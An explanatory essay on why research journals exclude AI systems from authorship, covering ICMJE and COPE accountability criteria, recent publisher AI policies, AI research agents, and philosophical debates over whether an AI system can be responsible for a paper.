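# Accountability and the exclusion of AI systems from research authorship

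## Who counts as the author of a research paper, and how AI came to be excluded

An author of a research paper is a person or group named on it as deserving credit for the work and able to take responsibility for it. A paper's byline is the list of its authors. Researchers have argued about bylines for as long as they have worked in teams, mostly over which people to include. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also had to decide whether an AI system can be included. The organisations that advise journals on ethics quickly decided that it cannot.

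The two most important of these organisations here are the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose authorship criteria medical journals widely follow, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers on ethical standards generally. Both reason in roughly the same way. An author must be able to take responsibility for the paper, and an AI system cannot do so, so it cannot be an author, however much of the work it did. Both still allow researchers to use AI, such as a chatbot, to draft text or analyse data, as long as they disclose this and take responsibility for the result.

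### What a byline does

A byline gives credit, which committees rely on heavily when they hire, promote and fund researchers. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* begins by stating that authorship has academic, social and financial implications. ICMJE is also concerned about who gets left out. It advises editors to ask questions when a paper uses data from a low- or middle-income country but has no local author, and warns that such a paper may be rejected.

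Readers also use the byline to find out whom to ask about a paper. If a doctor notices that the patient numbers in a drug trial do not add up, the people on the byline have to give her an explanation, and if they have no good one, they have to correct or withdraw the paper. ICMJE reserves authorship for "those who deserve credit and can take responsibility for the work", so someone who deserves credit but cannot take responsibility does not qualify. Much of the argument about AI is about whether this rule is right, since AI systems now do work that would earn a human a place on the byline.

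Readers cannot tell from a byline who did what, so some journals publish a contribution statement that lists each person's part in the study. ICMJE strongly encourages editors to adopt this practice. But a list of contributions doesn't settle how large a contribution has to be to earn authorship, and ICMJE wrote its criteria to address that question.

### The four criteria

Under ICMJE's recommendations, an author is someone who has:

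1. contributed substantially to the idea or design of the study, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafted the paper, or reviewed it critically for its intellectual content;
3. approved the final version before publication;
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it gets a proper investigation and an answer.

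An author must meet all four ICMJE criteria, and everyone who meets them should be on the byline. Some of the criteria can be met in more than one way. A statistician who analysed the data and then criticised the draft can qualify without having designed the study or written any of the paper, but a technician who ran every experiment and never saw the manuscript does not qualify. A laboratory head may not keep a junior colleague off the byline by withholding the draft, because ICMJE requires that anyone who has made a substantial contribution get the chance to take part in the writing and to approve the final version.

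Authors have finished contributing, writing and approving by the day of publication, but their agreement to be accountable is a promise about what happens afterwards. It is a little less demanding than "all aspects of the work" suggests. An author promises that questions will be investigated and resolved, but doesn't promise to answer every one personally. A clinician on a genetics paper need not know how to repeat the sequencing. She does need to know which co-author is responsible for it, and ICMJE says she should have confidence in the integrity of her co-authors' contributions.

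The authors decide who meets the criteria. Editors do not arbitrate, and if the authors cannot agree, the journal should ask the institution where they did the work to investigate. The system therefore depends a good deal on researchers being honest about one another. Large collaborations sometimes publish under a group name, but each person the group counts as an author must still meet all four criteria and fill in their own disclosure form.

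One author also serves as the corresponding author, who communicates with the journal during submission, peer review and publication. This person usually handles the paperwork, such as ethics committee approval, clinical trial registration and the authors' declarations of interests. After publication, the corresponding author should remain available to respond to criticism and requests for data. The other authors stay accountable too, and ICMJE recommends that editors copy all of them into the correspondence. The role differs from that of a guarantor, a named person who takes responsibility for the integrity of the whole paper.

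People who meet fewer than all four criteria go in the acknowledgements. Raising money, general supervision of the research group, language editing and proofreading do not on their own make someone an author. Because readers may take an acknowledgement as a sign that the person endorses the findings, ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone acknowledged. The acknowledgements were already used for help short of authorship well before chatbots arrived, and ICMJE now says AI writing assistance should be reported there too.

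### How accountability entered the rules

Accountability became a separate criterion fairly late. The concern behind it dates to a run of research frauds in the 1980s. John Darsee, a heart researcher at Harvard, and Robert Slutsky, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, both fabricated data and published with long lists of co-authors. Some of those co-authors had little to do with the papers. They had shared the credit, but when the frauds came to light they could say very little about the data.

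ICMJE issued its first authorship criteria in 1985. It asked that every author have taken part in the work enough to take public responsibility for its content, and its present advice to large groups still uses the phrase "public responsibility". For years, though, the numbered criteria covered only contribution, writing and approval. The committee added the agreement to be accountable in 2013, so a co-author can no longer dismiss a fraudulent figure as someone else's responsibility.

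The criterion, then, was aimed at people who took credit for papers but avoided blame for them. Ten years later, editors used it to exclude AI systems from authorship, a case its drafters had no reason to consider.

### ChatGPT on the byline

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Resnik and Hosseini (2024) recount in *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* that within weeks some researchers were using it to write papers and naming it as an author. These papers included a preprint that tested the chatbot on questions from the United States medical licensing examination and an editorial in a nursing education journal. The preprint's later journal version did not list ChatGPT as an author, and the nursing journal issued a correction removing it from the editorial's author list.

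Editors reacted within about two months. In January 2023 the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) advised that chatbots cannot be authors. *Nature* announced the same rule, explaining that an author must be accountable for the work and an AI tool cannot be. It also asked researchers to describe in their papers any use of such tools. The medical journal *JAMA* and its sister journals barred "nonhuman" authors at the end of the month. *Science* went furthest, refusing both AI authors and any text written by an AI tool. COPE ruled out AI authors in February, and ICMJE did so in May.

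The *Science* journals dropped the stricter half of their policy, the ban on AI-written text, before the end of the year. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, they began to accept such text provided that authors disclose the tool and its version and remain accountable for accuracy. They still did not allow AI tools to be authors, or papers to cite sources that an AI tool had authored in whole or in part. Other publishers have since moved in much the same direction. Their rules on how researchers may use AI have become more relaxed, or at least more detailed, but they have kept the ban on AI authors.

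COPE's position statement is the shortest official account of why. COPE (2023) gives three grounds:

- An AI tool cannot take responsibility for the submitted work.
- It cannot declare whether it has conflicts of interest, meaning financial or personal ties that might bias the work, because it is not a legal entity.
- It cannot manage copyright and licence agreements, such as the one that authors sign with a publisher, again because it is not a legal entity.

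The statement then makes human authors fully responsible for the whole manuscript, including the parts that an AI tool produced, since the tool cannot take responsibility itself. They are also liable for any breach of publication ethics, and they must explain in the methods section, or a similar section, which tool they used and how.

### The rules in 2026

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in publishing, Section V, to its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* states that authors should neither list an AI system as an author nor cite one as an author. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* explains that chatbots and other AI tools cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The committee does not argue that AI tools contribute too little to count as authors, an argument that would weaken as AI systems became more capable.

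The rest of the guidance is about human authors, who have to disclose AI use in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures goes in the methods. Authors should check and edit what the tool produces, because it can sound authoritative while being wrong, incomplete or biased. They should be able to vouch that the paper contains no plagiarism in its text or images. An author who doesn't disclose AI use may have to correct the paper, and in some circumstances editors may treat the omission as misconduct.

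Several publishers revised their policies later in the year. In August the JAMA Network gave authors more detail on which uses of AI to disclose and how. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the network also reaffirmed authors' responsibility for everything they submit. The same month, Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, presented Elsevier's revised rules as a way to help researchers use AI with confidence. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now print an AI disclosure statement with every paper. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, assure authors that there is no penalty for using AI but stress that they are responsible for checking its output.

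The publisher PLOS joined them on 2 December, when Routledge (2026) explained the publisher's latest changes on AI use and disclosure in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. PLOS journals follow COPE's guidance, which includes the ban on AI authors. PLOS was already asking for more than most publishers. Earlier in the year, its *Ethical Publishing Practice* required authors to name each tool, describe how they had checked its output, and identify the parts of the study it had affected. If a language model helped to write the text, the hypotheses, interpretations and conclusions still had to represent the authors' own ideas. On a plain reading, that requirement goes beyond accountability, because a researcher could carefully check an AI system's hypothesis and be ready to defend it without it being the researcher's own idea.

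Zhang and Charbonneau (2024), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and scholarly publishing ethics*, set out to examine the policies of 80 leading journals across the sciences, the humanities, the social sciences and library science. Their full study appeared in 2026, and Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, cite it to support the statement that most publishers and journals now prohibit AI authors. Four papers, each on one area of medicine, give exact counts of the journals that have the ban in writing: *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals*, *Artificial intelligence in oncology publishing* and *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, which covers orthopaedics.

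| Field | Journals in the sample | Explicitly bar AI authors | The others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 100 | 97 | 3 do not mention AI |
| Endocrinology | 100 | 78 | 6 mention AI but not AI authorship; 16 do not mention AI |
| Oncology | 60 | 58 | 2 have no explicit ban |
| Orthopaedics and general biomedicine | 32 | 22 | 7 have an AI policy but no explicit ban; 3 have no AI policy |

The orthopaedic figure is much lower than the others because more of those journals have no stated policy on AI authorship, though they may still follow ICMJE or COPE. All the journals surveyed are medical, and ICMJE has the most influence in medicine, so the percentages probably should not be applied to history or mathematics.

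He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies on AI-written text at 5,114 highly ranked journals in all fields. In January 2025 about 70% of the journals had a policy. Of these, 3,556 allowed AI use if authors disclosed it, 27 prohibited it, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Most journals now allow AI use on the condition that authors disclose it, though authors don't necessarily comply.

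Some journals outside medicine are cautious about AI for reasons that have little to do with accountability. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* adopted an AI policy in October 2026 that its editors call precautionary and expect to revise. BSPS's *BJPS AI Policy* (2026) is based on a view of philosophy as something done by persons, for persons, with the aim of understanding and not merely of producing truths. In international relations, 35 journals and a book series have signed a joint commitment, IA over AI, to value human intellectual labour over artificial intelligence in what they publish. Editors who think this way could keep refusing AI authors even if a system could answer for its work, whereas ICMJE would need a new reason to do so.

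No recognised journal appears to accept AI systems as authors. The clearest exception among research venues is the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science at Stanford, which, as He and Bu note, requires papers to list an AI system as first author. Its organisers set it up as an experiment in AI-authored research, so it is not an established venue that changed its policy. Resnik and colleagues, who have argued against AI authorship since the first ChatGPT bylines, describe the question as apparently settled "at present", but they reopened it in October 2026 because the systems had changed.

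### AI research agents

When editors wrote the 2023 rules, they had in mind chatbots that returned text when a person typed a request. An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks with little step-by-step human direction. Given a goal, it breaks the problem down, plans a workflow and uses available tools, such as databases, software, other AI agents or laboratory robots. Such agents can review the literature, propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, analyse the data and write the paper. Most still work entirely on computers, but some direct robots that handle chemicals, materials or biological samples. Resnik and colleagues sort AI involvement in research into four stages, by how much the system does on its own and how far humans control it.

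| Stage | The role of AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers do not use AI. |
| 1 | AI is a tool with no autonomy, under human supervision and control. |
| 2 | AI acts as an assistant with a significant degree of autonomy, still under human supervision and control. |
| 3 | AI does its own research and generates its own knowledge, without substantial human supervision or control. |

They place present agents at stage 2, and add that some could probably operate close to stage 3, with significant limitations, if people let them. A project's stage therefore depends partly on what its supervisors permit, so two laboratories with the same agent could be at different stages. To show where this may lead, they imagine a scientist who assigns a project to an agent and hears back two weeks later that the data are in and a draft is ready. The scientist reads the draft, revises and approves it, and tells the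 agent to submit it. Under ICMJE's criteria, this scientist has reviewed and approved the paper and can agree to be accountable for it. It is much less clear whether assigning the project was a substantial contribution to the research. The agent did nearly everything else, but it cannot be listed as an author.

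## What it means to be accountable for a paper

The scientist who assigned a whole project to an agent could promise to be accountable for the work, as ICMJE's fourth criterion requires, as easily as any other researcher. It is less clear what that promise means. Journal rules use "responsible" and "accountable" more or less interchangeably, and the words cover several things: having caused a result, being able to explain it, vouching for it, being open to blame for it, and being liable to penalties. A claim that someone cannot be accountable for a paper might therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another.

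In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, an essay in American Scientist (2024), the philosopher Robert Pennock describes how an obscure incompatibility between the Mac and PC versions of Microsoft Excel kept some of his team's data from showing up in searches. This corrupted the team's results until they found the cause. Although Excel caused the error, readers would have written to Pennock's team if the wrong results had been published, and the team would have had to explain and correct them.

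### Causes and blame

Everyday speech blurs this difference by using "responsible" both for causes and for people who are to blame. Pennock points out that after a crash, investigators may conclude that brake failure was responsible and then ask whether the mechanic was responsible. Resnik and colleagues give the example of a mechanic who tells a driver that a faulty fuel pump was responsible for the car's loss of power. It would be silly to blame the pump, and sensible to repair or replace it.

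Their other example is a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage but is not to blame, because she cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles. Her parent may well be to blame. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an action if she caused it, is a moral agent (a being that can act on moral reasons and so can be praised or blamed), and had a duty related to the act. The child meets only the first condition, while the parent meets all three if failing to watch the child counts as part of the cause.

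Paying for damage is different from being to blame for it. When a child breaks a plate in a gift shop, the parent's fault is poor supervision. If she had been watching closely and the child was too quick, she might still pay for the plate, but it would be unfair to blame her.

The child also differs from the fuel pump in a way that matters for authorship, in that she can explain a little of what happened without being open to blame for it. If the shopkeeper asks why she picked up the plate, she may truthfully say that she wanted to see the picture on the bottom, whereas somebody has to take the pump apart and look.

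### Degrees of causal responsibility

Since most papers have many contributors, one might decide who is accountable by measuring how much each contributed to the result. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern offer a way to do this in *Responsibility and Blame*. They start from the familiar idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, they would still have won without any one of those votes, so no vote seems to have caused the victory.

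Their solution is to ask how much else would have had to change before the outcome did depend on the event. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed, the event's degree of responsibility for the outcome is

1/(*k* + 1).

An event that was not a cause at all gets zero.

In the 11–0 vote, five of the winner's supporters would have had to vote the other way, making the result 6–5, before any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

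These figures measure how critical each event was, so they do not have to add up to 1. They total 11/6 in the landslide and 6 in the close vote. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

The degree of responsibility does not settle who is accountable, though. Suppose a paper reports three positive experiments, any one of which would have been enough to establish its conclusion. Each experiment has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the conclusion, because the other two would have had to fail before it became critical. Now suppose a researcher faked one of them. If hers had been the only experiment, its degree of responsibility would have been 1. But her two colleagues' honest results do not make her fraud any less serious, and she has just as much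 to explain.

The measure also applies to things that nobody would blame. Chockler and Halpern use it on the states of computer programs and on the components of a system, where a degree of 1 means that a component is critical to the outcome. If the car lost power only because of the fuel pump, the pump has a degree of 1.

They leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and acknowledge that moral judgement needs both. Their separate measure, degree of blame, takes account of what a person knew. It is the average of the person's degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. For example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots at a prisoner, who dies. Only one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the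 others have 0. If each thought he had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern's formula for degree of blame leaves open the hardest question, which is what a person has a duty to find out. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Relative to what the doctor knew, his degree of blame is zero. A lawyer might reply that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what he would then have known, his degree of blame is high. Which figure applies depends on that duty. In much the same way, the blame of a co-author who never looked at the raw data depends on whether they had a duty to check it.

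Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, draws on work by Dastani and Yazdanpanah to make a similar criticism. Degree of responsibility leaves out what people know, what motivates them and what norms they accept, all of which help determine whether it is appropriate to hold them responsible. Authorship also raises a simpler problem. A co-author who had no part in producing a faulty figure has a degree of responsibility of 0 for it, yet under ICMJE's fourth criterion she has promised to help ensure that someone investigates it. Measuring her causal contribution would not reveal this duty, because it comes from her promise.

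### Explaining, answering and being blamed

Explaining a result is different from vouching for it. A university press officer may accurately explain how a study reached its conclusion without vouching for the study. The clinician on the genetics paper, by contrast, vouches for the whole study but leaves a colleague to explain the sequencing.

The philosopher Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes reasons that explain a fact from reasons that justify it. This distinction shows what the press officer's explanation lacks. A man asked why he is so short may be able to explain it, perhaps by mentioning his parents, but it would make no sense to demand that he justify it, because his height does not reflect any judgement of his. An author's decision to exclude twelve patients from an analysis does reflect a judgement, so readers can ask her to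 justify it as well as explain it.

Smith was replying to an article with the same main title, in which Shoemaker (2011) argues that there are three kinds of moral responsibility. Attributability concerns what an action shows about someone's character, but the other two, answerability and accountability, matter more here. On Shoemaker's definitions, people are answerable if they are open to assessment for the reasons they take to justify their actions. They are accountable if they are open to sanctions for breaking the basic demands of a relationship, and these sanctions can range from an expression of anger to public shaming or worse. Accountability in this sense is closer to being open to blame, and is narrower than what journals mean by the word, which includes giving reasons and correcting mistakes.

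Shoemaker illustrates the difference between being answerable and being accountable with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, although she dislikes them and has dropped increasingly heavy hints about what she would like. She is disappointed in him but keeps it to herself. In the second, she discovers that he has had several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

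A reader may ask a paper's author why she chose a particular statistical test, find her answer weak, and trust her next paper a little less. If the reader discovers that she invented the data, he will report her and expect a retraction and probably an investigation.

Smith thinks that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that these cases differ only in how serious the failure is. She changes the carnation story so that Martha finally loses her temper and asks George why he bothers. Martha is now reproaching him openly, but nothing about George or his conduct has changed, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired a new kind of responsibility. This is a good objection to Shoemaker's examples, but it may not defeat the distinction itself, because Shoemaker could reply that George was open to reproach all along and Martha had held back.

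If Smith is right, anyone who can properly be asked to justify a claim is also open to moral criticism if the claim breaks a norm. If Shoemaker is right, someone could owe readers reasons even though it would be wrong to punish them. He developed this possibility in a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, about people on the edges of moral responsibility. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a person may be responsible in one sense but not another, and so be open to some responses and not others. An authorship rule that requires only "responsibility" does not specify which kind an author needs.

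Liability is different again. Smith allows that legal punishment may have its own conditions, and liability often does not match blame. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee carelessly caused at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A researcher may deserve criticism for a sloppy paper without having broken any rule that carries a penalty. Resnik and colleagues note that under United States federal rules, an institution can find a researcher guilty of misconduct if she acted recklessly, even if not intentionally or knowingly. Somebody therefore has to decide where negligence becomes recklessness, and the decision can greatly affect her career.

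### Who may ask for reasons

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that accounts of responsibility pay too little attention to the person who asks for an explanation. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) begins with two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle: a person must have enough control over what she does, and she must know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh adds that she is also responsible *to* the people affected by her action. He calls them "responsibility patients" and argues that they may demand reasons for what she did.

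One of Coeckelbergh's examples is a judge who relies on a machine learning system's recommendation of a longer prison term but cannot explain it. She fails both by not really knowing what she is doing and by being unable to give the prisoner the reasons she owes him. Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible, so he places the duty to explain on the people who build and use such systems. Making the system easier to interpret is useful because it helps them carry out that duty.

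He does not think they have to explain everything. People who ask for an explanation rarely want the full causal history. They want the part that bears on their concern, so the person answering has to understand that concern. A patient taking a new drug may want to know whether the trial included people her age, while a statistician may want to know how the authors handled missing data.

After publication, authors have to answer criticism, share data and correct mistakes. They may also have to deal with questions from the media and the public and with allegations of misconduct, as Resnik and colleagues note. Most of this work involves no suspicion of wrongdoing. For example, an author may spend a week helping another laboratory work out why it cannot reproduce her result.

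Coeckelbergh's focus on those affected explains better than Smith's account why people who took part in a drug trial have a stronger claim on its authors than a curious reader does. It works less well when a reader finds a mistake in a proof about prime numbers. That reader should also get an answer, even if the mistake affects nobody's life. Smith's account handles this case more easily, because on her view a person is answerable for something if it would make sense to ask that person to justify it, even if nobody is currently in a position to ask.

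### What a name on a paper is for

If a paper's authors are the people who must answer for it, naming them should help readers in particular ways. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, list five things that people can do once they know who the author of a text is:

- **Keep a record.** They can track whether someone's work tends to be right or wrong, convincing or not. The paper calls this the ledger function.
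- **Ask for reasons.** They know who has to explain and justify what the text says.
- **Give people what they deserve**, such as praise, a grant, derision or punishment.
- **Judge how seriously to take it.** A declaration of war matters a great deal if a president wrote it and very little if someone's young niece did.
- **Settle who owes what to whom.** The author may be due royalties, or may owe an apology, a retraction or damages.

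Van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that a text without an author cannot support any of these five, and use this as part of their case that ChatGPT is not an author. But the five seem to have different requirements. A laboratory can record how often an instrument gives false readings, and decide how seriously to take the next one, without supposing that the instrument deserves anything. They would say that this assesses the readings and not an author. That is true, but it may be all a reader needs to decide whether to rely on the readings. Asking for reasons and giving people what they deserve are harder to do without a person.

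They also separate an author's responsibility from that of the people who make a text possible. A book's author answers for its statements, while its publisher answers for giving her the means to make them in a book. Similarly, a parent may have to apologise for a small child's rude remark, but the parent is not the remark's author.

None of the five functions requires the author to have written the sentences. This point is central to Pennock's account of scientific authorship. He argues that being the author of a scientific paper means authorising it as a fair representation of the evidence, and that writing the text is secondary, because scientific claims rest on evidence and not on anyone's say-so. At the early Royal Society, researchers commonly demonstrated their instruments and procedures in person. The written report is important because it makes the evidence available to people who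 were not present, but the discovery is separate from the writing.

He compares signing a paper to endorsing a cheque. A scientist who signs assures readers that she has checked the protocols, data and calculations and will stand by them. A researcher who fabricates data is like a forger whose cheques have bounced, and nobody will accept her endorsement again.

Van Woudenberg and colleagues describe a similar idea from the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff. If a snail crawling across a beach happens to leave a trail that reads "I love you", nobody has declared love to anyone. But if your partner writes "Really!" beneath it and signs her name, she has made the words her own. Similarly, the printed message in a greeting card means little until a friend signs it.

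Unlike Elizabeth, Pennock's scientist has to check what she adopts. A researcher who signs a report without reading it has adopted its words, just as Elizabeth adopted the snail's, but on Pennock's account she has also falsely told readers that she checked it. His account therefore requires authors to check a report even if they didn't write it.

Copyright law uses a different test for authorship. Moruzzi describes an American case in which a court treated a man as the author of a map because he had directed its preparation in detail, although a printer had drawn it. In another case, a promoter gave an animator a general brief and kept the right to approve the result, and the court held that the promoter was not the author. Approval was not enough without control over how the work took shape. It makes sense for courts to ask who shaped the expression, since that is what copyright protects,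 but readers of a scientific paper have more reason to ask who checked the evidence.

Still, authorising a paper is not enough to make someone its author, at least under ICMJE's rules. An outside auditor might check every calculation in a study and be willing to vouch for it without having contributed to the research. ICMJE would not count her as an author, and crediting her with the discovery would be unfair. Pennock agrees that credit has to be earned, and he proposes listing what each person did. His account explains why authors approve a paper and agree to answer for it, but requiring them to contribute to the research needs a separate justification, which is fairness in giving credit.

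If the Excel error had gone unnoticed and reached print, the different senses of responsibility could have applied to different parties:

| Sense | What it demands | Who or what it could apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Helping to bring the result about | Excel |
| Ability to explain | Knowing how the result came about | A software engineer who traced the fault |
| Answerability | Standing behind the claim and giving reasons for it to those who ask | The paper's authors |
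| Openness to blame | Being a moral agent and failing in a duty, with enough knowledge and control for blame to be fair | An author who knowingly skipped an agreed check |
| Liability | Falling under a rule that imposes a penalty or a debt | An author whom an institution found reckless, or an employer who had to pay for the harm |

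## Whether an AI system can be accountable

Excel caused the error in Pennock's data, but nobody could have asked it why. An AI research agent is a harder case. If a reader asks one why it left three samples out of an analysis, it will reply, and the reply may well be correct. Journals still keep the agent off the byline, and their reasoning amounts to a short argument:

1. Every author of a research paper must be accountable for it.
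2. No AI system can be accountable for a research paper.
3. Therefore no AI system can be an author of a research paper.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Some philosophers deny that authors must be accountable. That AI systems cannot be accountable is a separate premise, and people defend it for different reasons. They say that AI systems are not moral agents, that they cannot assert anything, that they cannot consent to publication, that they have no legal standing, or that no penalty would have any effect on them. One of these claims could be false while the others were true. A parliament could, for example, give AI systems legal standing without making them moral agents.

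Much also depends on whether "cannot" applies only to current AI systems or to future ones too. COPE states that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper and doesn't suggest that this might change. Philosophers who defend the ban tend to make a weaker claim. Van Woudenberg and colleagues compare their claim that ChatGPT cannot be an agent to the claim that you cannot be immortal, which is true of you as you are but might become false with some biological enhancement. Resnik and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current systems, so their argument needs checking again whenever the systems change.

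### Moral agency

Resnik and colleagues argue that AI research agents are not moral agents, and so cannot be morally responsible for a paper. They hold that acting on a moral choice requires a judgement that comes from understanding one's duty and an internal motivation to act on it, or in Kant's phrase, to do one's duty for duty's sake. A developer might train an agent never to fabricate data, and the agent's conduct would then match a duty of honesty. But in their view, the agent would neither understand that duty nor be motivated by it.

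They base this on a lack of evidence that present systems have the properties they think moral understanding and motivation require. Their examples are a body, consciousness, self-awareness, awareness of one's own thinking, a personal history, and emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. A lack of evidence doesn't show that these properties are absent, but it is a better reason for a journal's policy, because a journal has to decide now whom to accept as an author. They point out that an eight-year-old will probably be an adult in ten years, but nobody thinks this entitles her to vote today.

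Other philosophers require much less. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can act without an outside prompt, and can adapt how it acts. They count it as a moral agent if its actions can also do good or harm. An AI research agent that chooses drug doses for an animal study would probably qualify.

This lower standard does little to qualify the agent for authorship, however, because Floridi and Sanders reach it by separating moral agency from responsibility. Their moral agents also need not have free will or mental states. Floridi and Sanders can therefore describe the agent as a source of harm that somebody should correct, but journals require an author who is responsible for the harm.

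The philosopher Christian List, who has written about companies and other groups that act as agents, thinks that a nonhuman system could in principle have intentions, according to Moruzzi. To be responsible, the system would also have to meet other conditions, including knowledge, control and normative competence, which is roughly the ability to recognise what norms require and act accordingly. The conditions that Moruzzi reports do not include having a body or a capacity for guilt.

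Suppose an agent discovers that someone mislabelled a batch of samples. To meet List's conditions, it would have to know that using the batch could mislead readers, be able to stop the analysis, and treat the risk to readers as a reason to stop, even in situations unlike those in its training. Researchers could test much of this by watching what the agent does, but Kant's kind of motivation is far harder to test for, in machines or in people.

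Journals do not test whether human authors do their duty for its own sake. A researcher who feels no shame and stays honest only because he fears losing his job does not, yet ICMJE would still let him be an author. One could reply that he is at least capable of acting from duty, but that may not be true of everyone like him. One could also reply that members of his species usually are capable of it, but then authorship would depend on species membership, and Resnik and colleagues want the exclusion to depend on capacities. Their standard therefore seems too high for some human authors, and a standard low enough to admit all human authors might eventually admit an AI system.

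### Assertion

A research paper consists largely of assertions, and van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that a chatbot cannot make any. They rely on the philosopher William Alston's account, in which a person asserts something by explicitly presenting it and taking responsibility for its truth. Taking responsibility means opening oneself to blame or reproach if the claim is false. ChatGPT has more than once produced the false sentence "The capital of The Netherlands is Rotterdam." On this account, ChatGPT did not assert it, because ChatGPT cannot open itself to reproach.

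They say the same about promises, which matter here because ICMJE's fourth criterion is a kind of promise. To promise is to put oneself under an obligation, which they think ChatGPT cannot do. In their example, a student asks ChatGPT to promise that its rewrite of an essay will be clearer than the original. ChatGPT says yes, and the rewrite is clearer. If promising is just a social practice, ChatGPT seems to have taken part in it and kept its promise. They reply that ChatGPT's words merely matched what it did next, and that keeping a promise also requires having taken responsibility for doing what was promised.

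Some philosophers think that one can properly assert only what one knows. Van Woudenberg and colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT knows nothing, because it is right only when its training data happen to be right. Their argument is less convincing now that an AI research agent can run an instrument and report the reading. The agent's report depends on the sample rather than on what people have written online. If the sample had been different, the agent would have reported a different number, which is much closer to the way a human experimenter knows her results.

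Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and has beliefs, desires and plans. They start from everyday observations. Ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. They then work outwards through a series of connections:

- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about that topic, and anything that knows things also believes them.
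- Answering a question is a speech act, and a speech act is an action.
- Anything that acts has intentions, and so has goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

They treat these connections as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could overturn, not as truths by definition.

The two sides disagree about what a technical explanation shows. Van Woudenberg and colleagues think that computer science can explain everything ChatGPT does by the way it predicts words, so we need not suppose that it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever criticise this kind of reasoning. They point out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is also worth a hundred dollars. They argue that if the facts about word prediction explain how ChatGPT understands and answers questions, then it does understand and answer them. A sceptic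 who leaves understanding and answering off the list of things to explain has already assumed that ChatGPT does neither.

A similar complaint applies to their own starting point, since van Woudenberg and colleagues dispute that ChatGPT literally "tells" anyone anything. They compare such talk to saying that an automatic door "knew" someone was there. Cappelen and Dever argue that it is not loose talk of this kind, partly on the basis of when speakers take their words back. If pressed, most people will admit that the door only has a sensor, but they are less likely to withdraw the claim that ChatGPT answered their question.

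Philosophers have not settled whether an AI system can be accountable. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs have no literal meaning because literal meaning requires intentions that the models cannot plausibly have. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that the outputs have meaning but asks what ChatGPT's intention to communicate could consist in, a question that Cappelen and Dever leave open. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) defends a middle position, that talking with an AI system is real conversation even if its outputs are not true or meaningful in the way a justified human assertion is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so editors probably should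 not expect an answer soon.

Even if Cappelen and Dever's whole argument is correct, it does not show that ChatGPT is accountable. They argue that because ChatGPT answers questions, it has knowledge, beliefs and intentions, and can reason. They mention that the argument might be extended to moral evaluation, but they do not work this out, and they leave the ethical implications to later work.

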